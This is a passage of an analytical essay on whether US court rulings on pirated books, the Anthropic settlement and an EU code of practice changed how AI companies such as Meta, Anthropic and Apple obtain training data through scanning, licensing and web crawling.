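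The ruling in Meta's own case does less to explain its conduct. Chhabria excused Meta's downloads two days after Alsup condemned Anthropic's, yet Meta has a scanning project and has signed a licence with Condé Nast. Meta may have feared that another judge would follow Alsup, particularly after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. It still faced claims that it had shared pirated files. Or it may have wanted text that the pirate libraries lacked.

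Better data is a plausible motive for every developer. Books printed before 2022 contain almost no AI-generated text, which is now common online. ISBNdb, a company with a large database of books, used this fact to advertise bulk purchases for AI developers, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. Developers would have needed better data even if Alsup had never ruled. That need also explains interest in books that raise no copyright question. Harvard has released nearly a million public-domain books for training, five times as many volumes as Books3 (*Massively More Training Text*). Boston's public library has used the demand for training data to help pay for scanning old French-language newspapers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?*

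Publicity can change behaviour without any ruling. ISBNdb withdrew its offer nine days after 404 Media wrote about it. The company blamed the backlash, called the offer "a test of market interest" and denied ever buying or scanning a book for AI training (404 Media). Publicity from Bartz could instead have encouraged competitors to copy Anthropic's method, since Alsup's opinion described it in enough detail for them to do so.

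In July 2025, less than three weeks after Alsup ruled in California, the European Commission published a voluntary code in which AI companies promise not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. If a signatory stopped using pirate sites that summer, the timing alone would not show whether it was responding to the California rulings or the European code.

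Sag gives another reason for caution. He argues that Alsup and Chhabria announced no new rule, because courts had allowed similar copying for two decades. A developer whose lawyers already agreed with him would have learned little about training from either judge, but much more about piracy from Alsup. The cost of the settlement would have reinforced Alsup's ruling on piracy.

On the public evidence, Alsup's ruling and the settlement probably encouraged companies to scan more books and made using pirated ones look much more expensive. They had little visible effect on web crawling, and they may have either increased or reduced licensing. The Hendrix case may produce more direct evidence of how a trial ruling affected a company's decision than anything published so far. Apple's internal documents could show when it decided to expand Project Borders and whether anyone cited Bartz.
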